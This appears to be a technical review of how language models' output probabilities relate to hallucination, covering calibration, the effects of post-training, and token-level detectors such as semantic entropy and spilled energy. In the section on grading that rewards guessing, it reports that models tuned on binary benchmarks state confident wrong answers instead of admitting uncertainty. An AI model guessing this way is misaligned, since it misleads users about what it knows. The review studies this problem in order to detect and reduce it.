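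If 80% of texts repeat a myth, the loss is lowest when the model gives the myth a probability of 0.8. The distribution is then as peaked as it would be for a fact that 80% of texts agree on, so no measure of its shape can distinguish the myth from the fact. Kalai and colleagues list errors copied from training text among the causes of hallucination, under the label "garbage in, garbage out".

TruthfulQA, a set of questions paired with false but statistically appealing answers, tests for this problem. One question is whether you can teach an old dog new tricks, and the tempting answer is the proverb's, that you can't. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the pretrained GPT-4 did only slightly better on these questions than GPT-3.5, although it was far more capable in general. Accuracy improved greatly after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a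 model towards answers that people rate highly. OpenAI did not check whether the feedback data overlapped with the test. GPT-4 still answered "Presley" instead of the correct "Perkins" when asked for the surname of a rock singer called Elvis whose father was an actor.

### Rare facts

Other facts appear too rarely in the training data for a model to learn them. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model with about 600 billion parameters, for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to respond only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in the autumn.

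Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work one out from others. Kalai and colleagues therefore relate the error rate to the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of items seen once in a sample to estimate the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model should be wrong on at least about 20% of birthday questions. The precise statement, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

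error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the singleton rate, E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to a question (364 for birthdays), N is the number of training examples and δ is the calibration gap. With s = 0.20 and δ = 0, the bound is 0.08 for a million examples and 0.19 for a billion, so the simple version of the rule needs a lot of data.

Since δ is subtracted, a base model can have a lower error rate than the bound allows for a calibrated model only by being miscalibrated. Calibration therefore limits accuracy, but it also makes errors easier to detect. When a model has no information about a birthday, the distribution with the lowest expected loss is spread evenly over all 365 dates and has an entropy of 5.9 nats. A date sampled from it is almost certainly wrong, but the high entropy indicates that the model is uncertain. The three different dates from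 DeepSeek-V3 fit this pattern.

Some errors are unrelated to rarity. DeepSeek-V3 also answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts to count the letter D in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to a poor model of the task, since the network receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, counts correctly. The calibration argument does little to rule out such errors because it concerns averages over many questions, and a model that is well calibrated overall can still be confidently wrong on one narrow type of question.

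### Early measurements

In an early study, *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) found that the probabilities from T5, BART and GPT-2 were not well calibrated on question answering.

Two years later, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, got much better results with Anthropic models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters. They labeled the possible answers with letters and read off the model's probability for each letter. In this format, the largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of tests, including TruthfulQA. Calibration generally improved with model size, and improved further when the prompt contained worked examples.

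The answer format mattered a great deal. A lettered list reduces each answer to one token, so different wordings of the same answer no longer split its probability. It also lets the model compare a few concrete options, which is easier than judging each one alone. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" sharply reduced both accuracy and calibration, because even the largest model chose that option too rarely.

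Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(True) for free-form answers. The model first writes an answer, then receives a second prompt containing the question, the proposed answer, and a choice between (A) true and (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to option A. This reduces a statement of any length to a single token's probability, but requires another pass through the model.

Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. With 20 examples it was reasonably calibrated, although the examples improved calibration more than AUROC. Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were correct much more often than answers overall. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before it judged one of them also helped, mainly on tasks with short answers. Models of every size were better at judging answers from smaller models, perhaps because a model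 is more likely to rate its own mistakes as plausible.

The same researchers trained another output, P(IK), to predict from the question alone whether the model would answer correctly. The 52-billion-parameter version reached an AUROC of 0.86 on TriviaQA, the quiz dataset they trained it on, but only 0.62 on school mathematics.

In the same period, OpenAI published evidence that post-training disturbs calibration. Two plots for GPT-4 on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, compared the model's confidence in each option with how often that option was right. The two matched closely before post-training and much less well afterward. But the effect varied across models and tests. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, compared with 55% for GPT-3.5 at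 a similar probability.

Kadavath and colleagues had seen the same effect in their own RLHF models, and using a single temperature of 2.5 largely removed it on three tests. This suggests that RLHF had mostly sharpened the distributions by a similar amount everywhere. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause distortions that adjusting the temperature can't fix.

*Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) tested whether stated confidence could substitute for token probabilities. It asked ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude to state their confidence as part of the answer, and compared it with the models' probabilities on three question sets. The stated confidence was typically better calibrated, often with half the calibration error. But the probabilities for these closed models were estimates from ten sampled answers per question, so the comparison gives little evidence of how well calibrated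 their actual logits were. The paper did have log-probabilities for Llama-70B, an open model, and RLHF generally made their calibration worse.

### Why reward training sharpens distributions

Reinforcement learning has a different objective from pretraining. Take a group of questions that look alike to the model, where its leading answer is right 71% of the time and its second answer is right the other 29%. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. If the model gives probability p to the leading answer, its expected reward is

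0.71p + 0.29(1 − p) = 0.29 + 0.42p

Expected reward is highest at p = 1, whereas the pretraining loss is lowest at p = 0.71. Always giving the leading answer yields an average reward of 0.71, while sampling in proportion to the true chances yields 0.59. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) also notes that maximising expected reward can produce models that put most of their probability on a single output.

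Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes the result as redistributing probability within the pretrained distribution. In the ideal case, training multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's expected reward and β is the strength of the penalty, then rescales. With β = 0.1, the leading answer in the example rises from 0.71 to 0.99. In another group of questions, where the two answers are right 55% and 45% of the time, the leading answer rises only from 0.55 to 0.77. Both confidences are now too high, but their order is unchanged. Post-training can therefore ruin calibration while preserving the ranking a detector needs, although real training is much messier than this formula.

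### What recent models show

Nakkiran and colleagues ran the largest test of these ideas, with more than 650 evaluations on models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, some post-trained and some not. For each question, they sampled 50 answers at temperature 1 and grouped those with the same meaning. They took the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence, and counted the model as right if that group matched the reference answer. This method measures the distribution over meanings, which single-token probabilities only approximate.

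Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, on both quiz questions and mathematics. Models below one billion parameters were about as well calibrated as large ones, and calibration error did not correlate with accuracy. Many of the post-trained versions were miscalibrated, usually by being overconfident.

The researchers compared three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers with the same loss as pretraining), and one trained further by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to favour preferred answers over rejected ones. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. This fits the theory, which links calibration to the pretraining loss, but the comparison covers only one family of models.

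Written reasoning also made even base models poorly calibrated in mathematics, where they were unexpectedly underconfident. On school problems, the most common final answer was almost always right, but it made up a much smaller share of the samples than that accuracy would justify. The theory predicts poor calibration here because a model can't predict the result of a calculation it hasn't yet done.

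*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, a 2026 paper, complicates the favourable result for supervised fine-tuning. The paper asks models to produce random outputs with stated probabilities and measures total variation distance, which is the share of probability that is in the wrong place. A model asked for a fair coin that produces heads 90% of the time has a distance of 0.4. For OLMo 2, whose developers released every training stage, the distance rose at each one:

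| Stage of OLMo 2 | Distance from the requested distribution |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.236 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.321 |
| After DPO | 0.411 |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 0.442 |

Base models did not reliably follow requests for randomness either, but instruction training made them worse at it. The effect also appeared in a Mistral model whose developers describe supervised fine-tuning without RLHF, while more pretraining on program code did not cause it. Following a request for randomness is a different task from answering a quiz question, so this result need not conflict with the one on quiz questions. Still, a model trained to match text can only learn to match the text in its training data, and example answers written for instruction training may be more uniform than ordinary writing.

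The chat format may be another cause. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out that earlier studies had tested instruction-tuned models only in that format. These models often begin with a word like "Certainly" or "Sure", so first-token probabilities reflect conversational style more than facts. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) summarises a related finding that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own output than in the same answer from the user. The layout of the prompt can therefore change a detector's score for an identical statement.

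Reasoning models are usually trained with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that this training makes models overconfident in wrong answers. It finds that the gradient that raises accuracy conflicts with the gradient that lowers calibration error. Separating the two objectives improved calibration and kept accuracy level with that of a standard method. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) also concludes that rewarding correctness does not produce calibration, and trains a separate confidence output alongside the answer. Both methods give users a better confidence score, but this does not necessarily mean that they restore the calibration of the token probabilities.

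Training can change token probabilities. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned 12 models from four families on prompts that asked for samples from mathematical distributions. The models then followed requested distributions much more closely, even when the type of distribution was absent from the training data or the request was in ordinary language. This result doesn't show whether their probabilities on factual questions also become more reliable.

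Lower entropy after post-training is hard to interpret. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) explains that average entropy can fall during reinforcement learning because the model has dropped errors, trimmed redundant wording or lost valid alternative solutions. In its experiments with Qwen2.5-3B, average entropy did not consistently track reasoning performance. So an entropy threshold chosen on a base model may be wrong for the chat model built from it.

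### Grading that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues give another reason why post-trained models state wrong answers when they could say "I don't know". Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and zero for anything else. Guessing therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever the guess has any chance of being right. For example, a guess with a 10% chance has an expected score of 0.1, while "I don't know" scores zero. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine used this kind of grading, and the tenth gave only partial credit for expressing uncertainty. Developers who tune their models to score well on such benchmarks are in effect training them to guess.

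"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence target t in each question, then giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points, so an answer with confidence c has an expected score of c − 9(1 − c), which is positive only when c is above 0.9. A model with a 71% chance of naming a country's capital correctly would lose 1.9 points on average by answering, so it should abstain.

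The argument is about what a model writes and doesn't imply that its token probabilities become peaked. A model could guess on every question and still spread its probability over many candidates. The logits would then show uncertainty that the text leaves out. The risk is that reinforcement learning both discourages "I don't know" and concentrates the distribution on the guess.

### Neurons that regulate entropy

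Some of the spread in the output distribution comes from components that adjust overall confidence without favouring any particular answer. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues studied these components in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B (*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, 2024).

Each neuron in the last layer adds a fixed vector, multiplied by the neuron's activation, to the hidden state. For most neurons, this vector directly raises the logits of some tokens and lowers those of others. Entropy neurons have long vectors, but these have almost no direct effect on the logits because they point in directions that the final matrix maps to nearly zero. GPT-2 Small has about a dozen such directions among the 768 dimensions of its hidden state.

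These neurons work through layer normalisation, which divides the hidden state by its standard deviation before the final matrix turns it into logits. A large addition in a direction the final matrix ignores raises the standard deviation, so the division shrinks the rest of the hidden state. The gaps between logits shrink in proportion, as they do at a higher temperature. If an entropy neuron doubled the standard deviation, the Australian example would change as it does at a temperature of 2. The entropy would rise from 0.71 to 0.95, but Canberra would remain the most likely token.

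To test this mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues fixed one neuron at a time at its average activation and measured the change in loss on 25,600 tokens of web text. They then repeated the test while holding the normalisation factor constant. In GPT-2 Small, this made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but for six entropy neurons it removed a substantial part of the effect on loss, and in some cases most of it. In Llama 2 7B, fixing such neurons changed the entropy but rarely the top token.

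One neuron in GPT-2 Small illustrates the mechanism's purpose by preventing very large losses when the model is confidently wrong, though it slightly raises the loss when the model's prediction is right. For example, the model wrongly gave "otherapy" a high probability after the fragment "Mes", and the neuron reduced the resulting loss. The neuron is also active when text repeats. In one experiment, the model read the same 100 tokens twice in a row, which made the second half very easy to predict. Holding the neuron at its average activation from the first half cut the entropy in the second half by up to 70%.

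"Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models" describes token frequency neurons, which move the output distribution towards or away from the overall frequency of each token in the training text. As the entropy of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model's output rises, the distribution comes closer to these frequencies, so the model may be defaulting to common tokens when it is uncertain.

This is good evidence that training produces mechanisms that regulate confidence, as we would expect from the calibration argument. It also means that two tokens can differ in entropy because of a general adjustment, even when the competition between answers is otherwise the same. The experiments measured errors in predicting text but didn't include factual questions, and the effects varied between models.

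### Using a larger model to identify missing knowledge

Even a perfectly calibrated distribution can be flat either because the model lacks knowledge or because many continuations are good. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) tried to separate these cases token by token in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*.

"Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models" uses a larger model as a stand-in for the true distribution of continuations, which nobody knows. If a small model is uncertain about a token and a large one is confident, the small model probably lacks knowledge. If both are uncertain, the text is probably open-ended at that point. The main experiment paired the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA with versions of about 30 and 65 billion parameters, on Wikipedia articles created after the models' training data ended.

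The researchers selected tokens where the small model's entropy was between 2 and 3 bits (1.4 to 2.1 nats) and the large model's entropy was either close to zero or in the same range. They balanced these two groups by size and by preceding token. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the small model's hidden state, to predict which group a token belonged to without using the large model's output as input.

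| Small and large model | Test text | Linear probe, AUROC | Entropy threshold, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B and 30B | Wikipedia | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| LLaMA 7B and 65B | Wikipedia | 0.93 | 0.54 |
| Pythia 1.4B and 12B | Wikipedia | 0.87 | 0.59 |

Probes trained on Wikipedia also worked on code, European Parliament proceedings and question-and-answer forums, with AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.88 for LLaMA and 0.67 to 0.80 for Pythia. This makes it less likely that the probes had only learned which words tend to precede names and dates.

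The small model's hidden state thus contains information, absent from its entropy, about the type of uncertainty. However, the contrast with the entropy threshold is somewhat artificial, because the researchers deliberately chose tokens from a narrow range of entropy so that entropy would be of little help. Across all tokens, the small and large models' entropies were strongly correlated. The researchers also did not test whether other features of the output distribution, such as the margin, could partly replace the probe.

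A second method needs no training. It completes a copy of the prompt with one of the small model's candidate tokens, places that copy before the original prompt as a hint, and checks whether the model repeats the token. A model that lacks the fact should copy the hint, while one that sees several valid next tokens should not. Using the lowest entropy across several hints, Ahdritz and colleagues obtained AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.71 with the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA as the small model, but only 0.53 to 0.54 with Pythia models, close to guessing.

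The probes' high scores also depend on leaving out ambiguous cases. Including tokens on which the large model had intermediate entropy lowered accuracy for the 7B and 65B pair from about 85% to 75%. The test sets contained equal numbers of both types of token, unlike ordinary text. The large model is also an imperfect stand-in for the truth. The method labels a token as open-ended when both models lack the relevant fact, and when the large model assigns high probability to a popular falsehood, the method treats it as knowledge that the small model is missing.

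## How well do scores without training pick out wrong answers?

The simplest detectors compute a score directly from the output distribution, without labelled examples. On short factual questions, the better scores reach AUROCs of about 0.7 to 0.9 with models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They are less reliable when a model can phrase its answer in many ways, and the best method differs between models. Post-training often makes a model overconfident, but it can leave the order of its confidences mostly intact, and a detector needs only that order to decide which answers to check first.

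### The first token of a short answer

Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, tested one of the cheapest scores. The model answers a question once, with greedy decoding. The method skips any leading spaces, punctuation and prefixes such as "Answer:", then takes the distribution at the next token. It keeps the 100 most likely candidates, rescales their probabilities to sum to one, and computes their entropy H. First-token confidence is

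φ = 1 − H / ln 100

The score is 1 when one token has all the probability and 0 when all 100 tokens are equally likely. The Australian example has an entropy of 0.71, so its score is 0.85.

The experiment used three instruction-tuned models and 1,000 questions from each of two datasets, TriviaQA and PopQA, the latter of which includes many little-known subjects. The models were told to answer in as few words as possible and were given no documents. A larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, compared each answer with a list of accepted answers.

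The main competing score was agreement between answers. Gabriel and Wang sampled ten more answers per question and measured the share that matched the greedy answer in meaning. They identified matches with a natural language inference (NLI) model, which classifies whether one text entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another. They also asked each model to state its confidence from 0 to 100. The table shows AUROCs.

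| Questions | Model | First-token confidence | Agreement in meaning | Stated confidence | Answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.887 | 0.874 | 0.632 | 27% |
| PopQA | Mistral 7B | 0.842 | 0.775 | 0.701 | 25% |
| PopQA | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.895 | 0.867 | 0.782 | 19% |
| TriviaQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.794 | 0.778 | 0.614 | 64% |
| TriviaQA | Mistral 7B | 0.727 | 0.724 | 0.696 | 62% |
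| TriviaQA | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.772 | 0.741 | 0.774 | 52% |
| Mean | | 0.820 | 0.793 | 0.700 | 42% |

Gabriel and Wang checked whether these differences were stable by resampling the questions 1,000 times and comparing the scores on each resample. First-token confidence was significantly better than agreement in meaning in three of the six combinations of model and dataset. They therefore describe first-token confidence as matching agreement in meaning, which takes more compute.

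The two scores also carry much of the same information. Their correlation ranged from 0.54 to 0.76. Using logistic regression to combine first-token confidence with the other score, which requires ten extra answers per question, raised the AUROC by only 0.021 on average over first-token confidence alone. The largest gain was 0.045, for Mistral on TriviaQA.

One likely reason is that ten samples estimate the distribution only roughly. The agreement score can take eleven values, from none to all ten. Suppose a model would repeat one answer 95% of the time and another 85% of the time. All ten samples would agree in about 60% of trials for the first answer and about 20% for the second, so the two answers would sometimes tie. The entropy has no sampling noise because it is computed from the distribution itself.

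The method depends on the answer starting with the fact. If the model wrote "The capital of Australia is Canberra", the first token would be "The", which the skipping rule doesn't remove. Names can also share a first token. A model that gives New Zealand and New Caledonia similar probabilities may still have a first-token confidence close to 1, because both names start with "New". Gabriel and Wang did not try other values of K or compare their score with whole-sequence probability or P(True), so its advantage over other scores that take little compute is unknown. Answer length accounted for little of the effect.

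### The paraphrase problem

Suppose a model describing Jupiter's size gives "big" and "huge" a probability of 0.5 each. The entropy is 0.69. It would also be 0.69 if the two words were "big" and "small", although the uncertainty would then be about the size and not just the wording, because the token probabilities don't show which words mean the same thing.

In *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) distinguish the distribution over tokens from the distribution over meanings. The distribution over meanings depends on an outside rule for deciding when two texts, such as "10 cents" and "$0.10", mean the same thing. Changing that rule can change the measured uncertainty even when the model stays the same.

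#### Semantic entropy

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed semantic entropy in 2023. It measures the spread over meanings in three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, with sampling turned on.
2. Group the answers that have the same meaning.
3. Compute −Σ p(c) ln p(c), where p(c) is the share of probability in group c.

Suppose ten samples contain "Canberra" four times, "the city of Canberra" three times and "Sydney" three times. The entropy over the different strings is 1.09. Merging the first two leaves groups of seven and three, with a semantic entropy of 0.61. The simplest version counts answers, as here, and needs only the generated text. Another version sums the answers' sequence probabilities within each group.

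The usual rule groups two answers together if each entails the other. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Pesaranghader and Li, 2026) describes a version that instead turns each answer into a vector and groups nearby vectors. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026), methods that compare sampled answers by entailment generally had higher AUROCs than those that use vectors.

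Repeated generation uses most of the extra compute. Generating ten samples and a greedy answer takes about eleven times as much compute as generating one answer. The NLI model must also compare each answer with a representative of each existing group, which takes up to about 30 comparisons for ten answers in three groups. Pesaranghader and Li add that the sampling settings need tuning, since too much randomness inflates the entropy and too little hides real inconsistency.

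#### Claim-conditioned probability

Fadeeva and colleagues introduced claim-conditioned probability in 2024 for checking individual claims in longer texts. It works on a single output. For each token, the method takes the most likely alternatives and substitutes them one at a time. An NLI model then classifies each altered text as entailing, contradicting or being neutral towards the original. The token's score is

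(probability of the options that keep the meaning) / (probability of the options that keep or contradict it)

The formula counts the written token among the options that keep the meaning, and it leaves out neutral alternatives because they would make a different kind of claim. Suppose the model writes "Jupiter is big", with probabilities of 0.4 for "big", 0.3 for "huge", 0.1 for "small" and 0.2 for "cold". "Big" and "huge" keep the meaning and "cold" is left out as neutral, so the score for "big" is 0.7/0.8, or 0.875, compared with its own probability of 0.4. The method multiplies the scores of all the tokens in a claim and subtracts the product from one to get the claim's uncertainty.

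This method doesn't require extra answers from the model, but it needs the top alternatives for each token and an NLI model to compare each one with the original. With ten alternatives per token, a 100-token text takes about 1,000 short comparisons. Another model also has to divide the text into claims. Substituting one token at a time can handle a synonym such as "huge" for "big", but not longer paraphrases. Replacing "Canberra" with "the" leaves the unfinished sentence "The capital of Australia is the", which an NLI model can't judge properly.

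#### Relevance-weighted token scores

Duan and colleagues published relevance weighting in 2024. Its token-level version is TokenSAR, which weights each token by how much deleting it changes the meaning. The token's relevance r(i) is one minus the similarity between the answer with and without it, and the final score is a weighted average of the surprisals:

Σ w(i) × (−ln p(i)), where w(i) = r(i) / Σ r(j)

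This method needs one comparison per token and only the probabilities of the written tokens. It reduces the influence of filler words but doesn't combine the probabilities of synonyms. If the model writes "huge" with a probability of 0.5, deleting the word changes the meaning a lot, so its surprisal of 0.69 still gets a high weight. Duan and colleagues also have a sentence-level version, which raises an answer's probability when other sampled answers resemble it. This accounts for synonyms but again requires sampling several answers.

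| Method | Extra answers | Work for a second model | Merges paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | About ten | Comparing answers with each other | Yes |
| Claim-conditioned probability | None | Several comparisons per token, plus splitting the text into claims | Single words only |
| TokenSAR | None | One comparison per token | No |

### Treating logits as evidence

Some researchers look for the missing information in the raw logits. Ma and colleagues, who treat the level of the logits as evidence, developed a method called LogTokU. It sorts tokens into four cases, which they illustrate with a medical answer from LLaMA-2:

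| Evidence | Distribution | Interpretation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Even | The model lacks knowledge | Recommending chromium to diabetes patients |
| Weak | One leader | It lacks knowledge but has a suggestion | Repeating a medicine named earlier |
| Strong | One leader | It is sure | The fixed phrase "has been" |
| Strong | Even | It knows several suitable options | A comma that other words could replace |

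Only the first case counts as unreliable. To turn this into a number, the method uses the K largest logits as the parameters α(k) of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible sets of probabilities. It then computes the expected entropy:

AU = −Σ (α(k)/α₀) (ψ(α(k) + 1) − ψ(α₀ + 1))

where α₀ is the sum of the α(k), and ψ is the digamma function, which behaves much like a logarithm. AU represents aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty, EU, comes from the formula K / Σ(α(k) + 1). A token's reliability is 1/(AU × EU), and an answer's reliability is the average over its least reliable tokens.

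For the Australian logits of 5, 4 and 2, AU is 0.95 and EU is 0.21, which gives a reliability of 4.9. Adding 10 to each logit changes AU to 1.07 and EU to 0.07, so the reliability rises to 13.7 even though every softmax probability stays the same.

Ma and colleagues tested LogTokU on TruthfulQA with six Llama models of 3 to 70 billion parameters. They counted an answer as correct if BLEURT, a learned measure of similarity, scored it above 0.5 against a reference answer. LogTokU had AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.80, compared with 0.64 to 0.73 for entropy and 0.49 to 0.63 for semantic entropy. TruthfulQA is a hard test for semantic entropy because a model that has learned a popular falsehood may repeat it in every sample.

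In a second experiment, models labelled the emotions in tweets and could offer a second label when EU was low. This rule scored 1.6 to 11.4 percentage points higher than the best alternative, which for five of the six models was to offer a second label when entropy was high.

A weakness of the AU formula is that it depends on the ratios between logits, while softmax depends on their differences. Logits of 15 and 14 have a ratio close to 1, so the formula treats them as almost equal, although softmax makes the first token *e* times as likely as the second. When logits are large, the score may therefore mostly reflect their overall size.

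Small changes to the calculation can matter too. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (2025) defines a token's reliability as −AU × EU, which ranks individual tokens in the same order as the original formula but can reverse the ranking of whole answers. Suppose the two least reliable tokens have products of 0.1 and 0.4 in one answer, and 0.2 and 0.2 in another. The original formula gives averages of 6.25 and 5, so the first answer looks more reliable, but −AU × EU gives averages of −0.25 and −0.20, so the second looks more reliable.

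*Semantic Energy* groups sampled answers by meaning and computes its score from raw logits. Semantic entropy is zero for every question whose sampled answers all have the same meaning, but a score computed from logits can still differ between such questions.

### Spilled energy

Minut, Dewidar and Masi (2026), in *Spilled Energy in Large Language Models*, compare logits at two consecutive steps. The first quantity is the logit of the token the model writes. The second is the log-sum-exp of all the logits at the next step. If the model is interpreted as assigning an unnormalised score, or energy, to each text, both quantities measure the same thing: the score of everything written so far. They should therefore be equal. Spilled energy is the gap between them:

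ΔE = z(w) − ln Σ exp(z′(j))

where z(w) is the written token's logit and z′(j) are the logits at the next step. Suppose "Canberra" has a logit of 5 and the next step has only two candidates, a full stop with a logit of 9 and a comma with 6. The log-sum-exp is 9.05, so the gap is −4.05.

Ordinary training does not force the two quantities to match, as Minut and colleagues acknowledge. Adding 10 to every logit at every step would leave the gap unchanged, but adding an amount that differed between steps would change it without affecting any probability. The paper defines the gap first in terms of energies and then in terms of logits, and the two expressions have opposite signs, so anyone who implements the score should check on labelled answers which direction indicates an error.

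The main experiment covers nine benchmarks, including quiz questions, mathematics, film reviews and tests of language understanding. When an answer has several tokens, the main version of spilled energy uses the lowest value among them. The table gives the average AUROC over all nine benchmarks for spilled energy, the written token's logit, and marginal energy, which is the negative log-sum-exp alone.

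| Model | Written token's logit | Marginal energy | Spilled energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3 Instruct | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Mistral | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Mistral Instruct | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

The results behind these averages vary widely between datasets. With Llama 3 Instruct, spilled energy had an AUROC of 0.87 on TriviaQA but 0.55 on Winogrande, which tests what pronouns refer to, and 0.48 on film reviews. The comparison also omits the most obvious baselines, the answer token's softmax probability and its entropy. Spilled energy usually beats a raw logit, but that is a weak baseline because a logit's level has no fixed meaning.

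Marginal energy was also inconsistent. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the version of marginal energy based on the highest value had an AUROC of 0.90 for Llama 3 Instruct but 0.11 for the base model. An AUROC of 0.11 means the score separated right from wrong answers well, but in the reverse direction. A user without labelled answers couldn't know which direction to expect.

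Spilled energy also depends on finding the tokens that contain the answer. Punctuation and the first words of sentences often cause false alarms, because many continuations are plausible there. Minut and colleagues report that restricting the score to the answer tokens improved the AUROC of spilled energy by about 24% and that of the plain logit by 9%. They locate the answer by matching strings in multiple-choice tasks. For open-ended tasks, they extract it with a separate Mistral 7B model, so the method requires a second model even though it requires no training.

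Spilled energy also separated correct from incorrect sums of 13-digit numbers, even when the error was between 1 and 10. However, the researchers created the incorrect sums by altering correct ones, and a model may give an inserted digit a lower probability than it would give its own mistakes.

### Rankings across models

No method is best in every setting. Ou and colleagues compared 16 methods on direct answers to quiz questions, school mathematics problems and programming tasks. Deg and EigV had the best average results across seven measures and four small open models. Both sample several answers and use entailment to measure how similar each pair is. Deg measures how weakly the answers are connected on average, and EigV estimates how many separate groups they form. Whole-sequence probability came next and was the best method that needs only one answer.

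The AUROCs on TriviaQA show how much the order depends on the model:

| Method | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-sequence probability | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| P(True) | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Deg | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.84 |

Whole-sequence probability beats semantic entropy by about nine points with Qwen3 4B but trails it by about 22 with Llama 3.2 3B. By contrast, Gabriel and Wang found that a single distribution did as well as ten samples with a Llama model. The difference may be because they used only the first answer token, while the token scores here cover the whole answer and so include uncertainty about phrasing. The benchmark doesn't test this explanation, and the two Llama models also differ in size and version.

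Sampling did much worse with DeepSeek-V3, the only large model in the benchmark. Its interface did not provide token probabilities, so the researchers tested only methods that work on text. On TriviaQA, none of them had an AUROC above 0.58. The model may give the same answer every time whether or not it is right, which would leave little disagreement to measure. On school mathematics, however, one method that combines agreement with the model's own assessment reached 0.81. The TriviaQA result suggests that findings from small models may not apply to large ones.

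Two of the benchmark's datasets provide little evidence about ranking. The small models got nearly all the mathematics problems wrong without written working, and the programming set has only 164 tasks. AUROCs on these two datasets often have error margins of three to five points, and many are close to 0.5.

### Short answers, long texts and supplied documents

Token scores work best on short closed-book answers, which a model gives without any documents. The fact takes up most of the answer, there are few ways to phrase it, and it can be checked against a list of reference answers. Performance still varies with the type of question. First-token confidence had a mean AUROC of 0.875 on PopQA but 0.764 on TriviaQA. Gabriel and Wang suggest that TriviaQA's longer and more varied answers give sampling methods more information.

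Written reasoning increases the advantage of sampling. When Ou and colleagues asked Qwen3 1.7B to reason before answering TriviaQA questions, the AUROC of perplexity fell from 0.71 to 0.66, while that of Deg rose from 0.70 to 0.84. On school mathematics with reasoning, Deg reached 0.88 and perplexity 0.64. Perplexity averages over all the reasoning tokens, many of which have little to do with whether the final answer is right. Deg benefits because different chains of reasoning tend to agree on a correct result. On programming tasks, though, reasoning slightly lowered the average performance.

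Long texts are also harder to score because they can contain both true and false claims. Pesaranghader and Li note that semantic entropy measures the uncertainty of the whole response in such cases. To find the doubtful claim, a user has to split the text into single facts and sample answers about each one. A biography with 20 facts and ten samples per fact would need 200 extra generations. Claim-conditioned probability doesn't need these extra generations, so in principle it suits long texts better. Simple averages of token scores also do poorly on the HALT detector's benchmark of varied tasks.

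The closest evidence on answers from a supplied document comes from two versions of HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. In one version, the prompt includes relevant passages. The table shows the AUROC of spilled energy in experiments by Minut and colleagues.

| Model | Without passages | With passages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 Instruct | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Mistral Instruct | 0.91 | 0.97 |
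| Gemma 3 4B Instruct | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Gemma 3 1B Instruct | 0.86 | 0.72 |

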